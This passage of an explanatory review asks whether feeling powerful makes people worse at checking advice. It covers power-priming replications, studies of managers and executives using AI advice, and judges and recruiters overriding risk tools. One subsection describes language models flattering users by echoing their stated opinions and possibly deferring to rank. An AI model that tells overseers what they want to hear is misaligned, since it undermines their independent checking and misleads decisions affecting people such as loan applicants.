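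Two later papers found similar trouble with the method. One of them, *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* (Rinderknecht, 2019), loosely replicated work by Fast and colleagues online, using workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Many of these workers dislike writing about their memories. Recalling power did not improve their mood as expected, and it was a comparatively weak way of manipulating power. The missing change in mood may not matter much, but the weak effect on power is more serious, because Fast and colleagues had found that the sense of power, not mood, accounted for the link between power and overconfidence.

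Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell (2023), in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, preregistered three studies, recording their plans before collecting the data. They expected people who felt powerful to worry less about their reputations. The first study used the writing task, and the second used words related to power. Neither method reliably changed how powerful people felt. A modified writing task in the third study did make people feel more powerful, but it had no detectable effect on their concern for their reputations.

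The third study is more informative than the first two. An experiment tests the effects of power only if its prime changes how powerful people feel. If the prime does this and their behaviour stays the same, the result counts against the theory, at least for that behaviour.

None of these replications involved advice. As of December 2026, there appears to be no preregistered replication of the experiments on power and advice taking, and no meta-analysis of them. The question has been open for about fifteen years, which is surprising because people use the finding to explain the mistakes of presidents and chief executives.

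A replication would need far more people than the original experiments had. As a rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d takes about 16/d² people in each of two groups. See and colleagues had about 85 people per group in the coin-jar experiment, enough to detect an effect of roughly d = 0.43. When Cusack and colleagues combined their data with those from the original experiments, they estimated power's effect on motor skill at 0.19, which would take about 440 people per group to detect. If power affects advice taking no more strongly than that, See and colleagues were somewhat lucky to find a significant difference, and their figures probably exaggerate it.

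### Easy and difficult memories

Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) defended the writing task in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*. They proposed that the failures occurred because the task works only when a memory of power comes to mind easily. People who have to search for one may conclude that they don't have much power, which would cancel the memory's effect.

In one experiment, researchers asked 202 people to describe either two or eight occasions when they had felt powerful or powerless. Most people can easily think of two, but thinking of eight is hard. After describing two occasions, the powerful group rated their confidence at 5.26 out of 7 and the powerless group at 4.09. After eight, the ratings were 4.76 and 4.62, and the difference was no longer significant.

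In the other three experiments, people recalled a single occasion and later rated how easy it was to recall. Only those who found it easy showed the expected effects on confidence and on willingness to defy a landlord or break the speed limit. Across all participants, power increased confidence but had no significant effect on defiance or speeding.

This explanation is plausible, and the experiment with two and eight memories is reasonable evidence for it. The experiment also partly addresses the worry that participants guess the study's purpose. Describing eight experiences of power should make the purpose more obvious than describing two, yet it had less effect. However, participants who had tired of the task may also have been less inclined to do what the researchers seemed to want.

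It's less clear that difficult memories explain the failed replications. When Lammers and colleagues asked for only one memory, participants in every experiment rated the ease of recall above 5 out of 7 on average. Unless people in the failed replications found recall much harder, most of them should have shown the effect. Participants also rated ease after the researchers had measured the outcome, so their behaviour could have influenced their ratings. An independent team could test the explanation properly by measuring ease first and using it to predict who would show the effect.

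The experiments also compared high power only with low power. Lammers and colleagues included a control group in the first one for another purpose, and its average confidence was 5.26, roughly midway between the high-power and low-power groups. People who described two experiences of power in the later experiment had the same average. Comparisons between separate experiments are risky, but this one suggests that much of the large gap in the later experiment may have come from people who felt powerless.

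If ease of recall matters, the student experiments might understate the effect of power on senior people, because a head of lending can probably recall having had power over someone more easily than a first-year student can. That would strengthen the case against senior checkers, but nobody seems to have tested this prediction with advice.

### Who collected the data

Another concern about the experiments by Tost and colleagues is that one of the three authors was Francesca Gino. In 2023, after an 18-month investigation, Harvard placed Gino, a professor at its business school, on leave and asked journals to retract four of her articles because of concerns about data tampering. She denies wrongdoing.

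Gino wrote two papers on power with Tost and Larrick: the 2012 paper on advice, and *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013), on how a leader's power affects a team. Neither is among the four papers in dispute, which Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020. The disputed 2012 paper was about whether people are more honest when they sign a form at the top.

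After Harvard's decision, six researchers who had published with Gino created Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind her other work. They asked her 143 co-authors whether she had been involved in collecting the data for each study. The Many Co-Authors table lists her as involved in collecting the data for all four experiments in the 2012 paper on advice and all three studies in the 2013 paper. Her two co-authors on these papers responded about both.

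These answers are not evidence that anything is wrong with either paper. As Many Co-Authors worded it, "involved" could mean that a study ran on Gino's survey account, that she managed the research assistants or that she received the data from somebody else. Many Co-Authors also published the answers without checking them.

Harvard's findings against Gino stand, but no court has decided whether they are correct. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and on 2 November 2026 a federal judge ruled for the university on all eight claims in her lawsuit. According to *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026), the judge found that Harvard had substantial evidence for its decision but did not determine whether she had committed misconduct. Later that month, Gino asked him to reconsider her breach-of-contract claim. Chavez and Devine Guzmán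 reported on 30 November that there was still no final judgment and that Harvard's defamation claim against her was pending.

A dispute about other papers is not a good reason to discard these two. The advice experiments do need an independent replication, mainly because their effects are so large and the argument against the senior checker depends on them so heavily. Without these experiments, the smaller effects that See and colleagues found would still suggest that feeling powerful makes people use less advice, but there would be no direct evidence that it makes people worse at telling expert advisers from novices.

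### What remains without the writing task

Someone who distrusts power priming can still use studies that measured people's existing power or assigned them a role.

| Study | Source of power | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues, 208 business students | Self-rated power at work | Slightly lower ratings for taking advice | Power may not be the cause |
| See and colleagues, 63 students | Self-rated power | Less weight on advice | Self-assurance could explain it |
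| De Wit and colleagues, 49 supervisors | Self-rated power | No overall link with taking advice | Small sample |
| Fast and colleagues, fourth experiment | Measured power at work | More overconfidence, but only when something brought power to mind | No advice |
| Fast and colleagues, fifth experiment | Assigned high or low role | Larger losses on bets, except among people made to doubt their competence | No advice |
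| De Wit and colleagues, 72 students | Everyone assigned a powerful role | More use of advice when the role sounded like a responsibility | Nobody without power |

Measured power is closer to what an organisation cares about. A manager's authority over salaries lasts for years, while a feeling of power produced by two minutes of writing may fade before the experiment ends. But researchers can't randomly assign people to management jobs. Managers differ from their staff in age, skill and confidence, and any of these could affect how they treat advice. The results are also mixed.

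Assigned roles avoid that problem because people get power by chance. The claim about overconfidence has fairly good support because the effect appeared with assigned roles as well as with written memories. But Fast and colleagues compared high-power roles with low-power ones, so some of the difference may have come from unusually cautious bets by people in the low-power roles.

The evidence on advice has a larger gap, because none of these studies randomly gave power to some people and not others and then measured how both groups used advice. The evidence that power causes people to take less advice, rather than just being correlated with taking less, therefore comes entirely from the writing tasks.

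Researchers could fill that gap with existing methods by giving some participants real control over a partner's pay, giving other pairs equal control, and showing everyone both right and wrong advice. They could use the equal pairs to tell whether power or powerlessness was responsible, and the wrong advice to tell whether powerful people had become worse at checking or only harder to persuade.

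## Whether the effect carries over from human advisers to AI

In the experiments on power and advice described above, the advisers were people, or participants believed they were. Applying the results to AI assumes that people treat software's recommendations much like a colleague's. Whether they do depends partly on why power makes people use advice less. If powerful people are just surer of their own answers, they should discount a machine's advice too, but if they are defending their standing against a rival, they may see no reason to resist a machine.

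As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied people's power and then measured how well they told right AI advice from wrong. In *Leader Reaction Mechanisms to Employee-Generative AI Suggestions*, Han, Ma and Zong (2025) describe the research on how people take up advice from generative AI as insufficient, and outline a project comparing how leaders respond to suggestions from employees, AI and the two working together. The evidence so far comes from experiments that each test part of the argument.

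### Confidence in oneself and confidence in the machine

If power works through confidence, it should make people less willing to use AI, but the experiments that come closest to testing this seem to show the opposite. Ren and Hu (2026), in *Feeling powerful and less emotional*, had 229 people in China imagine either owning a company or being an employee of one. The participants then rated whether they would prefer an AI doctor (1) or a human doctor (8) to screen them for skin cancer. The imagined owners averaged 4.89 and the imagined employees 5.89, so feeling powerful went with less resistance to AI.

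That comparison had no control group, but Ren and Hu's experiment did. They gave 600 people a description of a hospital visit that addressed them with either the respectful Chinese word for "you" or the ordinary one. People who read the respectful version rated an AI doctor 6.59 out of 9, compared with 6.13 for the others, while ratings of a human doctor hardly differed. However, the respectful wording barely changed how powerful people felt (3.68 against 3.46, p = .052). It may have raised the AI doctor's ratings in some other way, perhaps by making an AI service seem less cold.

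In the third experiment, people who imagined being owners were more willing to accept an AI dating consultant than people who imagined being employees (6.01 against 5.11), but the two groups were about equally willing to accept an AI financial adviser (6.06 against 6.02). Ren and Hu propose that power makes people rely less on their feelings, and that much of the resistance to AI comes from unease, which matters less in financial decisions.

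These results are compatible with the confidence explanation, because none of the participants had an answer of their own to defend. A patient can't do the skin cancer screening, so the alternative to the AI is another professional, whereas the head of lending can use their own judgment instead. Power made no detectable difference in the financial adviser case, which is the closest of the three to a bank.

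People's willingness to rely on a machine depends on the alternative. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, told 403 people that they would estimate how an American state ranked for airline passengers, and that their bonus would depend on accuracy. Of those who could base the bonus on either a statistical model's estimate or another participant's, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model's estimate and their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the model, but people trusted their own estimates more than a stranger's. If power raises that self-confidence further, it should reduce the use of AI advice as well.

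That reduction could still leave powerful people using AI advice quite often. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues gave 202 people the same estimate of a stranger's weight and attributed it either to an algorithm or to other people. Participants gave the advice an average weight of .45 when it was attributed to the algorithm and .30 when it was attributed to people. In the coin-jar experiment by See and colleagues, a sense of power lowered the weight on advice by .07 compared with the control group. With the same reduction here, a powerful person would give the algorithm's advice a weight of .38, still more than the .30 that ordinary participants gave to advice from other people.

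Whether people prefer advice from humans or from AI isn't settled, though. A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* separated people who only evaluate advice from those who must decide whether to follow it, and found that those making actual decisions strongly preferred human advice. Logg and colleagues also collected their data before most people had used a chatbot.

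### Whether a machine can be a rival

Tost and colleagues argued that powerful people resist experts because an expert's knowledge threatens their standing. Seljeseth (2018), in *The Inevitable Thucydides's Trap?*, tested a version of this idea with an algorithm. She gave every participant a leadership role, but some were insecure leaders, who could lose their position if they made unsound decisions in the next part of the experiment (BI Norwegian Business School, *Why some leaders find it so difficult to listen to advice*, 2019).

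In the experiment with the algorithm, 198 students looked at four weeks of share prices for each of four Norwegian companies and predicted the price a week later. They then saw identical expert advice, attributed to either a person or a computer algorithm, and could revise their predictions.

| Leader's position | Weight on a person's advice | Weight on an algorithm's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | .27 | .46 |
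| Secure | .34 | .38 |

Insecure leaders used the advice much more when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. For secure leaders, the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. This fits the idea that insecure leaders ignore people's advice to avoid looking less competent than they are. It also counts against the idea that insecurity just makes people inflexible, because inflexible leaders would have ignored the algorithm too.

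In another of Seljeseth's experiments, with 127 students, secure leaders gave an expert's advice a weight of .42 and an average performer's .25, while insecure leaders gave them .30 and .28. The difference between these two patterns was uncertain (p = .08), but it suggests that powerful people can still recognise expertise as long as they don't feel threatened. Tost and colleagues also compared expert and average advisers, and in their last experiment, powerful people who expected to cooperate with the adviser made good use of expertise too.

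So there is some reason to think rivalry matters less with AI. But Seljeseth compared secure leaders with insecure ones and had no powerless group, so her results don't show how power itself affects the use of AI advice. The advice was also always correct, so the insecure leaders' openness to the algorithm helped them in this task. It would have hurt them if the algorithm had been wrong and they had followed it just as readily.

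Seljeseth assumed that computers do not compete for positions in human hierarchies, "at least for now". This assumption is weaker in 2026. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 31% said their leadership presented AI as an employee or teammate. These managers were more optimistic about AI, but also more worried about their jobs and less trusting of how their organisation would use AI.

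Leaders may also object more to AI that takes over their role than to AI that advises them. In *AI Leadership* (2025), leaders preferred AI-generated decisions when they didn't know the source, but preferred human leaders when they knew it. In the bank example, the head of lending might accept help from the screening system for years and then become much harder to persuade after hearing that the bank plans to automate approvals.

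### Feeling powerful over an AI system

Using the AI could also create a sense of power. Fast and Schroeder (2020), in *Power and decision making*, point out that throughout history people have experienced power only in relation to other people. Some AI systems, such as digital assistants, can seem like people of low rank, and giving them instructions may make a user feel powerful. Fast and Schroeder say it is unclear whether this feeling would have the same psychological effects as power over people.

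If the effect carries over to AI, it may not be confined to senior staff. A junior analyst with an obedient AI assistant could spend much of the day giving orders, and might become surer of their own judgment as a result. Gratch and Fast (2022), in *The power to harm*, describe AI assistants that interview job applicants, evaluate workers and negotiate deals as the user prefers. Someone who uses such a system has power over other people, even if they seem to be dealing only with software.

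Fast and Schroeder identify two main ways power influences decisions. It makes people focus more on their goals and more aware of what others expect of someone in their role. The effect of goal focus on checking would depend on the goal. A head of lending who wants to clear the day's files might approve the AI's recommendations faster, while one who wants to avoid bad loans might look harder for mistakes.

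The expectations attached to a role might also affect people differently when the adviser is an AI. De Wit and colleagues found that leaders took more advice when they saw their power as a responsibility. A manager may feel responsible for giving an employee a fair hearing, and the employee may be upset if the manager doesn't. Few people feel they owe software a hearing, so this reason for listening may disappear. A manager who decides on loans is still responsible to the applicant, but that is easier to forget when the applicant isn't in the room.

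There is good evidence that leaders consider their duties to people when they decide how to use AI. In four preregistered studies with 2,507 participants, Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2026, *Delegating (or not) to machines*) found that leaders were reluctant to let AI assistants communicate with employees for them. The leaders worried that this would make them seem less caring, especially on sensitive subjects, and were less reluctant to delegate the same communication to a human assistant. But the studies were about delegating communication, and a leader who insists on speaking to employees in person may still approve an AI's calculations without reading them.

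Wiles and colleagues come closer to testing how people check an AI they regard as a subordinate. They gave managers either five job descriptions or five budgets with deliberate errors to review and sign off. They told some managers that an AI tool had produced the drafts, others that an "AI employee" had, and the rest that a human employee had. The drafts were the same in all three groups.

Describing the AI as an employee had no detectable effect on the main outcomes across all the managers. But 23% of those surveyed worked in organisations that already listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. Among these managers, the description lowered the share of errors they caught by 7 percentage points, from roughly 44% to 37%, and raised requests for further review by 22 percentage points. It also led them to assign less responsibility for the work to themselves and more to the AI.

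This suggests that people may check AI less carefully when they think of it as a subordinate with its own responsibilities. It doesn't show that power over AI works like power over people, because the managers oversaw the "AI employee" differently from a human one. The finding also comes from a subgroup of at most about 290 people divided among three conditions, so another study needs to confirm it. Since everyone in the study was a manager, it can't show whether people without power would have reacted differently.

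### Whether power would let more mistakes through

Even if power changes how people use AI advice, it could lead to either of two opposite mistakes. If it makes people discount the advice, they will reject more of the AI's errors but also more of its correct recommendations. If it makes them read carelessly, they may accept errors they would otherwise have noticed.

Suppose three overseers each review 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Dunn is an ordinary checker. Ellis can tell right recommendations from wrong ones as well as Dunn can, but demands more evidence before accepting one. Ford skims the files and accepts most of the recommendations.

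| Overseer | Right accepted (of 80) | Wrong accepted (of 20) | Cases handled correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn | 64 | 8 | 76 | 1.09 |
| Ellis | 48 | 4 | 64 | 1.09 |
| Ford | 72 | 16 | 76 | 0.44 |

Compared with Dunn, Ellis blocks four more wrong recommendations but also blocks 16 more right ones. Ford gets as many cases right as Dunn but lets through twice as many wrong recommendations, so an organisation looking only at overall accuracy would see no difference between them.

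Discounting also does more harm as AI improves. If 95 of the 100 recommendations were right and the acceptance rates stayed the same, Ellis would reject 19 more right recommendations than Dunn and only one more wrong one. Preventing a very harmful mistake might justify that, but for most decisions it wouldn't be worthwhile.

Researchers can tell whether people are discounting AI advice or accepting it blindly by recording their first answers, as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) did. Discounting should make people switch to the AI's answer less often when it is right and keep their own correct answers more often when the AI is wrong. Blind acceptance should do the reverse. If power made people less likely both to switch to the AI's correct answers and to keep their own correct ones, they would clearly have become worse at checking.

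In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, 70 national security professionals and 301 online workers guessed a person's weight and estimated the chances of three events. They then saw advice attributed to either people or an algorithm. The online workers gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to people's, while the professionals heavily discounted both. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice was attributed to people, but the professionals' forecasts were less accurate when it was attributed to an algorithm.

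The advice wasn't always good, which makes the experiment more useful here than one where the adviser is always right. The advice gave a 20% chance that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, and Tesla didn't. It gave a 54% chance that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017, and Britain did. But it gave only a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016, and this happened on 29 December.

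Discounting the advice could have protected people from the poor forecast about sanctions, but for the professionals it did more harm than good overall. The main accuracy comparison combined all three forecasts, so it doesn't show whether the professionals resisted the poor one more than the others. An event given a 12% chance can happen without the forecast being a mistake. The professionals had forecasting experience, which is different from having power, so their resistance may not have come from rank.

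Managers may also have a reason to accept bad advice. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023), in *Managerial advice-taking*, asked 143 managers in German-speaking countries to forecast a year's sales of walking aids. A marketing expert or an AI recommended a figure, which the managers could adjust. The researchers deliberately produced the recommendations with a method that doesn't suit growing sales. Managers whose final forecast was more than 10% off had to write a justification, but some didn't have to if they left the recommendation unchanged.

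| Adviser | Average adjustment when managers could not shift the blame | Average adjustment when they could |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% |

Managers corrected the bad forecast only about half as much when they could shift the blame to the marketing expert, but slightly more when they could shift it to the AI. They seem to have found a human expert more useful as a scapegoat. However, the evidence for a difference between the human and the AI was borderline (p = .059), and the groups that could shift the blame had only 23 and 33 people.

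AI may now be easier to blame. Among managers who could blame the AI, those who felt comfortable interacting with it adjusted its forecast by 4.48%, compared with 6.85% for those who didn't, and many people now talk to AI systems every day. Wiles and colleagues also found that some managers assigned more responsibility to an AI when told it was an employee. A powerful person who wants protection from a superior's criticism may be safer accepting the AI's recommendation than overruling it.

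When people saw the advice may explain much of the contrast between these two experiments, because people in both stayed close to the number they started with. The security professionals made their own estimates first and then moved too little toward advice that was mostly useful. The sales managers saw the recommendation first and changed bad advice by only about 5% on average. Their final forecasts were still about 17% off, although random changes in sales would have caused some error even for a careful forecaster.

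If power makes people more certain of what they already think, it could strengthen both tendencies, and a powerful overseer's average use of AI advice might still look normal.

### Executives who consulted ChatGPT

An experiment with executives suggests that people in senior jobs don't always resist AI. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked about 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. After seeing a chart of recent prices, they privately predicted what the price would be in a month, as Çelebi (2025) describes in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. Half could then question ChatGPT, while the others discussed the stock with their peers, and afterward everyone could revise their forecast.

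The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that ChatGPT relied on past trends and that the executives readily treated it as an authority. They also suggest that ChatGPT lacked the emotional caution people bring to a discussion, and that talking in a group restrained the optimists.

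Stubbornness may not be the main danger, since the executives changed their minds for the worse. But the experiment had no low-power group, so it can't show that their positions contributed to this. Students or junior staff might have reacted the same way.

Some evidence suggests that they would have become more confident too. When Logg and colleagues asked ordinary participants to guess a stranger's weight, confidence rose by 8.6 points out of 100 after advice from an algorithm and by 4.5 points after the same advice from people. That advice was within a pound of the truth, so greater confidence was reasonable, whereas the executives became more confident while their forecasts got worse.

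The accuracy result also depends heavily on how one stock moved over one month. If Nvidia's price had risen faster, the same optimism could have made the ChatGPT users the better forecasters. A stronger test would use many stocks, some rising and some falling, and record what ChatGPT told each person. Researchers could then see whether the executives accepted good and bad answers equally readily. Talking to peers differs from using ChatGPT in many ways, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

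### When the AI agrees with its user

A chatbot may also raise people's confidence by agreeing with them. Language models often adapt their answers to a user's stated opinions, which researchers call sycophancy. In most of the power experiments, by contrast, the advisers' estimates stayed the same whatever the participant thought.

Suppose the head of lending believes that the builder has a 5% chance of failing to repay, while the true chance is 15%. An AI system asked a neutral question would estimate 13%. If the head gives this advice a weight of 0.5, the head's final estimate is 9%. But if the head first writes that the business looks sound, and the system lowers its estimate to 7%, the same weight produces a final estimate of 6%.

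The head has followed the advice to the same extent in both cases, but it helps much less in the second, because an adviser that has partly adopted the head's opinion is no longer independent. The head also sees a gap of two percentage points when it should be eight, and may reasonably feel that the system has confirmed the original judgment.

Power could make this worse if it leads people to state their opinions more firmly or ask questions that invite agreement. A model that deferred to rank would add to the problem, because a user who mentioned being head of lending would get a weaker challenge than an analyst asking about the same file. Making senior people more willing to listen wouldn't solve this, because the model would be repeating their own views.

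The risk is smaller when the system produces its recommendation before the overseer says anything, as the loan-screening system does in the bank example. The risk rises again if the head disagrees with the refusal and asks a chatbot to reconsider it, because the request reveals which answer the head wants.

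## Managers and judges who can overrule an algorithm

Some American judges and recruiters have worked with algorithmic recommendations for years, usually with full authority to ignore them. Their decisions affect people's jobs and freedom, and personnel and court records often show what happened next. But those records can't show how long a rejected applicant would have stayed in the job, or whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. Researchers have therefore had to find other ways to judge whether an override was right.

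Most of the algorithms in these studies were simple by current standards. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, found that most risk tools in use seem to rely on older statistical methods instead of machine learning. A typical tool adds up points for things like age and past convictions. The studies therefore show how people treat a fairly crude score, and people may respond differently to a system that can read the whole file and explain its recommendation.

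### Recruiters who hired against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call centre jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the ratings but could still choose whom to hire. Workers received several weeks of paid training, but half of those who left did so within 99 days, so the researchers used time in the job as their main measure of a good hire.

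After a site adopted the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. Hoffman and colleagues then examined 91,000 hires by 445 recruiters. They counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a yellow applicant while leaving a green one unhired, or a red applicant while leaving a yellow or green one unhired. Recruiters made 22% of the possible exceptions.

When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people they hired stayed about 6% less time, even compared with hires by recruiters at the same site who had similar applicants. A recruiter may make an exception because of something they learned in the interview that the test missed. But if that were the only reason for exceptions, recruiters who made more of them should have found better workers.

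That comparison is between recruiters rather than individual exceptions. To get closer to individual decisions, the researchers looked at applicants whom a recruiter had passed over but hired in a later month. Compared with the red applicants hired ahead of them, green applicants stayed about 14% longer and yellow applicants about 12% longer. Green applicants also stayed 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance.

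The records didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants turned the job down. The main result held when there were at least as many green applicants as vacancies, which makes this explanation less likely. Recruiters might also have been choosing people who would work faster but leave sooner. But in the six firms with data on hourly output, recruiters who made more exceptions didn't hire noticeably more productive workers.

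These recruiters overrode the test badly on average, but they weren't especially powerful. Hoffman and colleagues call them managers, though they worked in human resources and generally didn't supervise the people they hired. They had power over applicants, and perhaps over nobody else at work. So people can override an algorithm badly without being senior.

### Bail judges and the missing outcomes

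In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based tool recommended releasing about 84% of defendants before trial and detaining the rest. The judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations. The law allowed them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, which gave the researchers a clear standard for a good decision.

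Nobody can observe whether the defendants whom the judges detained would have missed court or been rearrested if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could therefore be anywhere from 0%, if all of these defendants would have done so, to 98%, if none would have.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed the range by using the court's roughly random assignment of judges to cases. Suppose two judges each get 100 similar defendants. One releases everybody, and 15 of the 100 miss court or are rearrested. The other releases the 80 who seem safest, and 13 of them, about 16%, miss court or are rearrested. Based on the first judge's results, a random 80 would have had a rate of about 15%, so the second judge would have done slightly better by choosing at random.

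Few judges release every defendant, so the researchers compared the judges' release rates with their defendants' misconduct rates and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for the defendants below each risk score and used the results to estimate how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge.

Holding the release rate constant separates a judge's skill from their leniency, much as signal detection theory separates discrimination from the threshold for saying yes. By this measure, a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but wants to release more of them performs as well as the algorithm.

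At the judges' actual release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than releasing defendants at random. The 69% estimate is much less certain, with a plausible range of about 41% to 97%. The 90% figure is more reliable, because at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and used best-case and worst-case assumptions beyond that.

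The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Years of experience, political affiliation and legal training didn't distinguish the two groups either. The only characteristic that predicted performance was a past career in law enforcement, and judges with that background were less likely to be in the better group.

The judges' performance seems to have depended on how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address and too little to warnings such as a threat to a victim. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The better judges reacted less to such cases. These contrasts are tentative because there were only 62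 judges, but a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, so the differences in performance weren't just luck.

The judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. Judges who question defendants and hear from both lawyers might have more useful information to add to an algorithm's score, or they might be distracted by more irrelevant details.

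Whether overriding a tool does harm also depends on how accurate the tool is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised trial of a risk tool in real court decisions, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and their error rates didn't differ detectably from those of judges who decided without it. The tool alone misclassified more defendants than the judges did, so the judges had good reason not to follow it every time.

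*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment in which a large European savings bank gave a human banker the final say over AI investment advice. The results went against the concern that people would override the AI inefficiently.

### Judges with other goals

The study of bail judges is easier to interpret than most because the law gave those judges a single goal, whereas sentencing judges have several. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies a tool that Virginia introduced statewide in 2002 to identify nonviolent offenders who could safely avoid jail or prison. Its recommendations influenced sentences. Offenders who scored just low enough to be recommended for leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who narrowly missed the cutoff. But judges still locked up more than half of the people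 the tool recommended for alternatives.

Stevenson and Doleac dealt with the missing outcomes by evaluating the whole policy instead of individual overrides. They counted new felony convictions within three years of sentencing for everyone, including people who were in prison for part of that time. They then compared the change in this rate between offenders who were eligible for the tool and those who weren't. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the tool less over time.

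Judges' treatment of young offenders helps explain this. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gave them higher risk scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. The chance of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points for young offenders relative to older ones. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

A judge who is lenient toward a 19-year-old may understand the risk of reoffending but decide that a young person deserves less punishment. Scoring these judges only on reoffending would make that leniency look like a mistake. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac describe the judges' departures from the tool as "suggestive of alternative objectives". They estimate that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

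According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the 2024 study also suggests that strict compliance would have raised reoffending slightly. This estimate is more tentative because Stevenson and Doleac had to assume that the people judges locked up would otherwise have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had noticed signs of danger that the score left out, the true increase would have been larger.

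Some departures from the tool are harder to defend. In the courts where the tool had the most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same score. Different goals don't explain the results on bail either, because Angelova and colleagues found much the same pattern when they analysed defendants of different ages separately and when they gave more serious crimes more weight.

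### Why these studies don't isolate power

All the bail judges had the same formal authority, so it can't explain why some used it so much better than others. It could still have made all of them somewhat worse, but to find out, researchers would need to compare them with a group that lacked it. The hiring study has the same limitation because it compared recruiters with one another.

Comparing judges with clerks, or executives with junior staff, would bring other problems. People who become judges may have been unusually sure of themselves before they were appointed. They may know things about a case that a clerk doesn't, or care about different outcomes. They also face different blame for mistakes. A clean test would give the same cases, with known outcomes, to people who differed only in power. Researchers could do that by assigning authority at random, or by following the same officials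 before and after a promotion that changed nothing else about their work.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, provides some evidence on lower-ranking officials. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement officers, who use a risk tool to help decide whether to detain immigrants, almost never overrode a recommendation to detain someone. The bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues overrode more than half of the detention recommendations they received. Hausman suggests that the reason may be that the officers answer to supervisors, while bail judges are independent.

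The officers overrode recommendations to release people well over half the time, so they may have been deferring to what they thought the agency wanted. Their behavior therefore may not show that people with less power defer more to algorithms. In June 2017, the agency stopped the tool from recommending release, and the tool began recommending detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Officers overrode it only slightly more often than before, and the share of people released fell from around 10% to around 5%. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

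The immigration officers in Hausman's comparison kept following the tool after a policy change had made its advice much less informative, so junior officials aren't necessarily better checkers than independent judges. However, immigration cases differ from criminal ones, and Hausman compared how often officials followed the tool, so we can't tell from this which group made better decisions.

Elections let researchers compare the same officials at different times. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their earlier behavior soon after the election. Their formal authority did not change, but they were in more danger of losing it before the election.

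The judges' greater use of the advice resembles the result of Seljeseth's experiment, in which leaders who might lose their position gave an algorithm's advice more weight than secure leaders did. But misconduct rates hardly changed when the judges used the advice more.

Fear of blame could explain the judges' behaviour even if their sense of power didn't change. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who wouldn't have. They can use a recommendation to deflect blame for either decision. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, and argues that the results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for their decisions.

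Responsibility can also make people reject advice. According to *Algorithm Augmented Work*, the most experienced workers in one study were best able to add to an algorithm's advice but rejected it because they felt more accountable if accepting it led to a bad outcome. Senior people often have more responsibility as well as more power, so either could explain a high override rate among them.

### The same official before and after promotion

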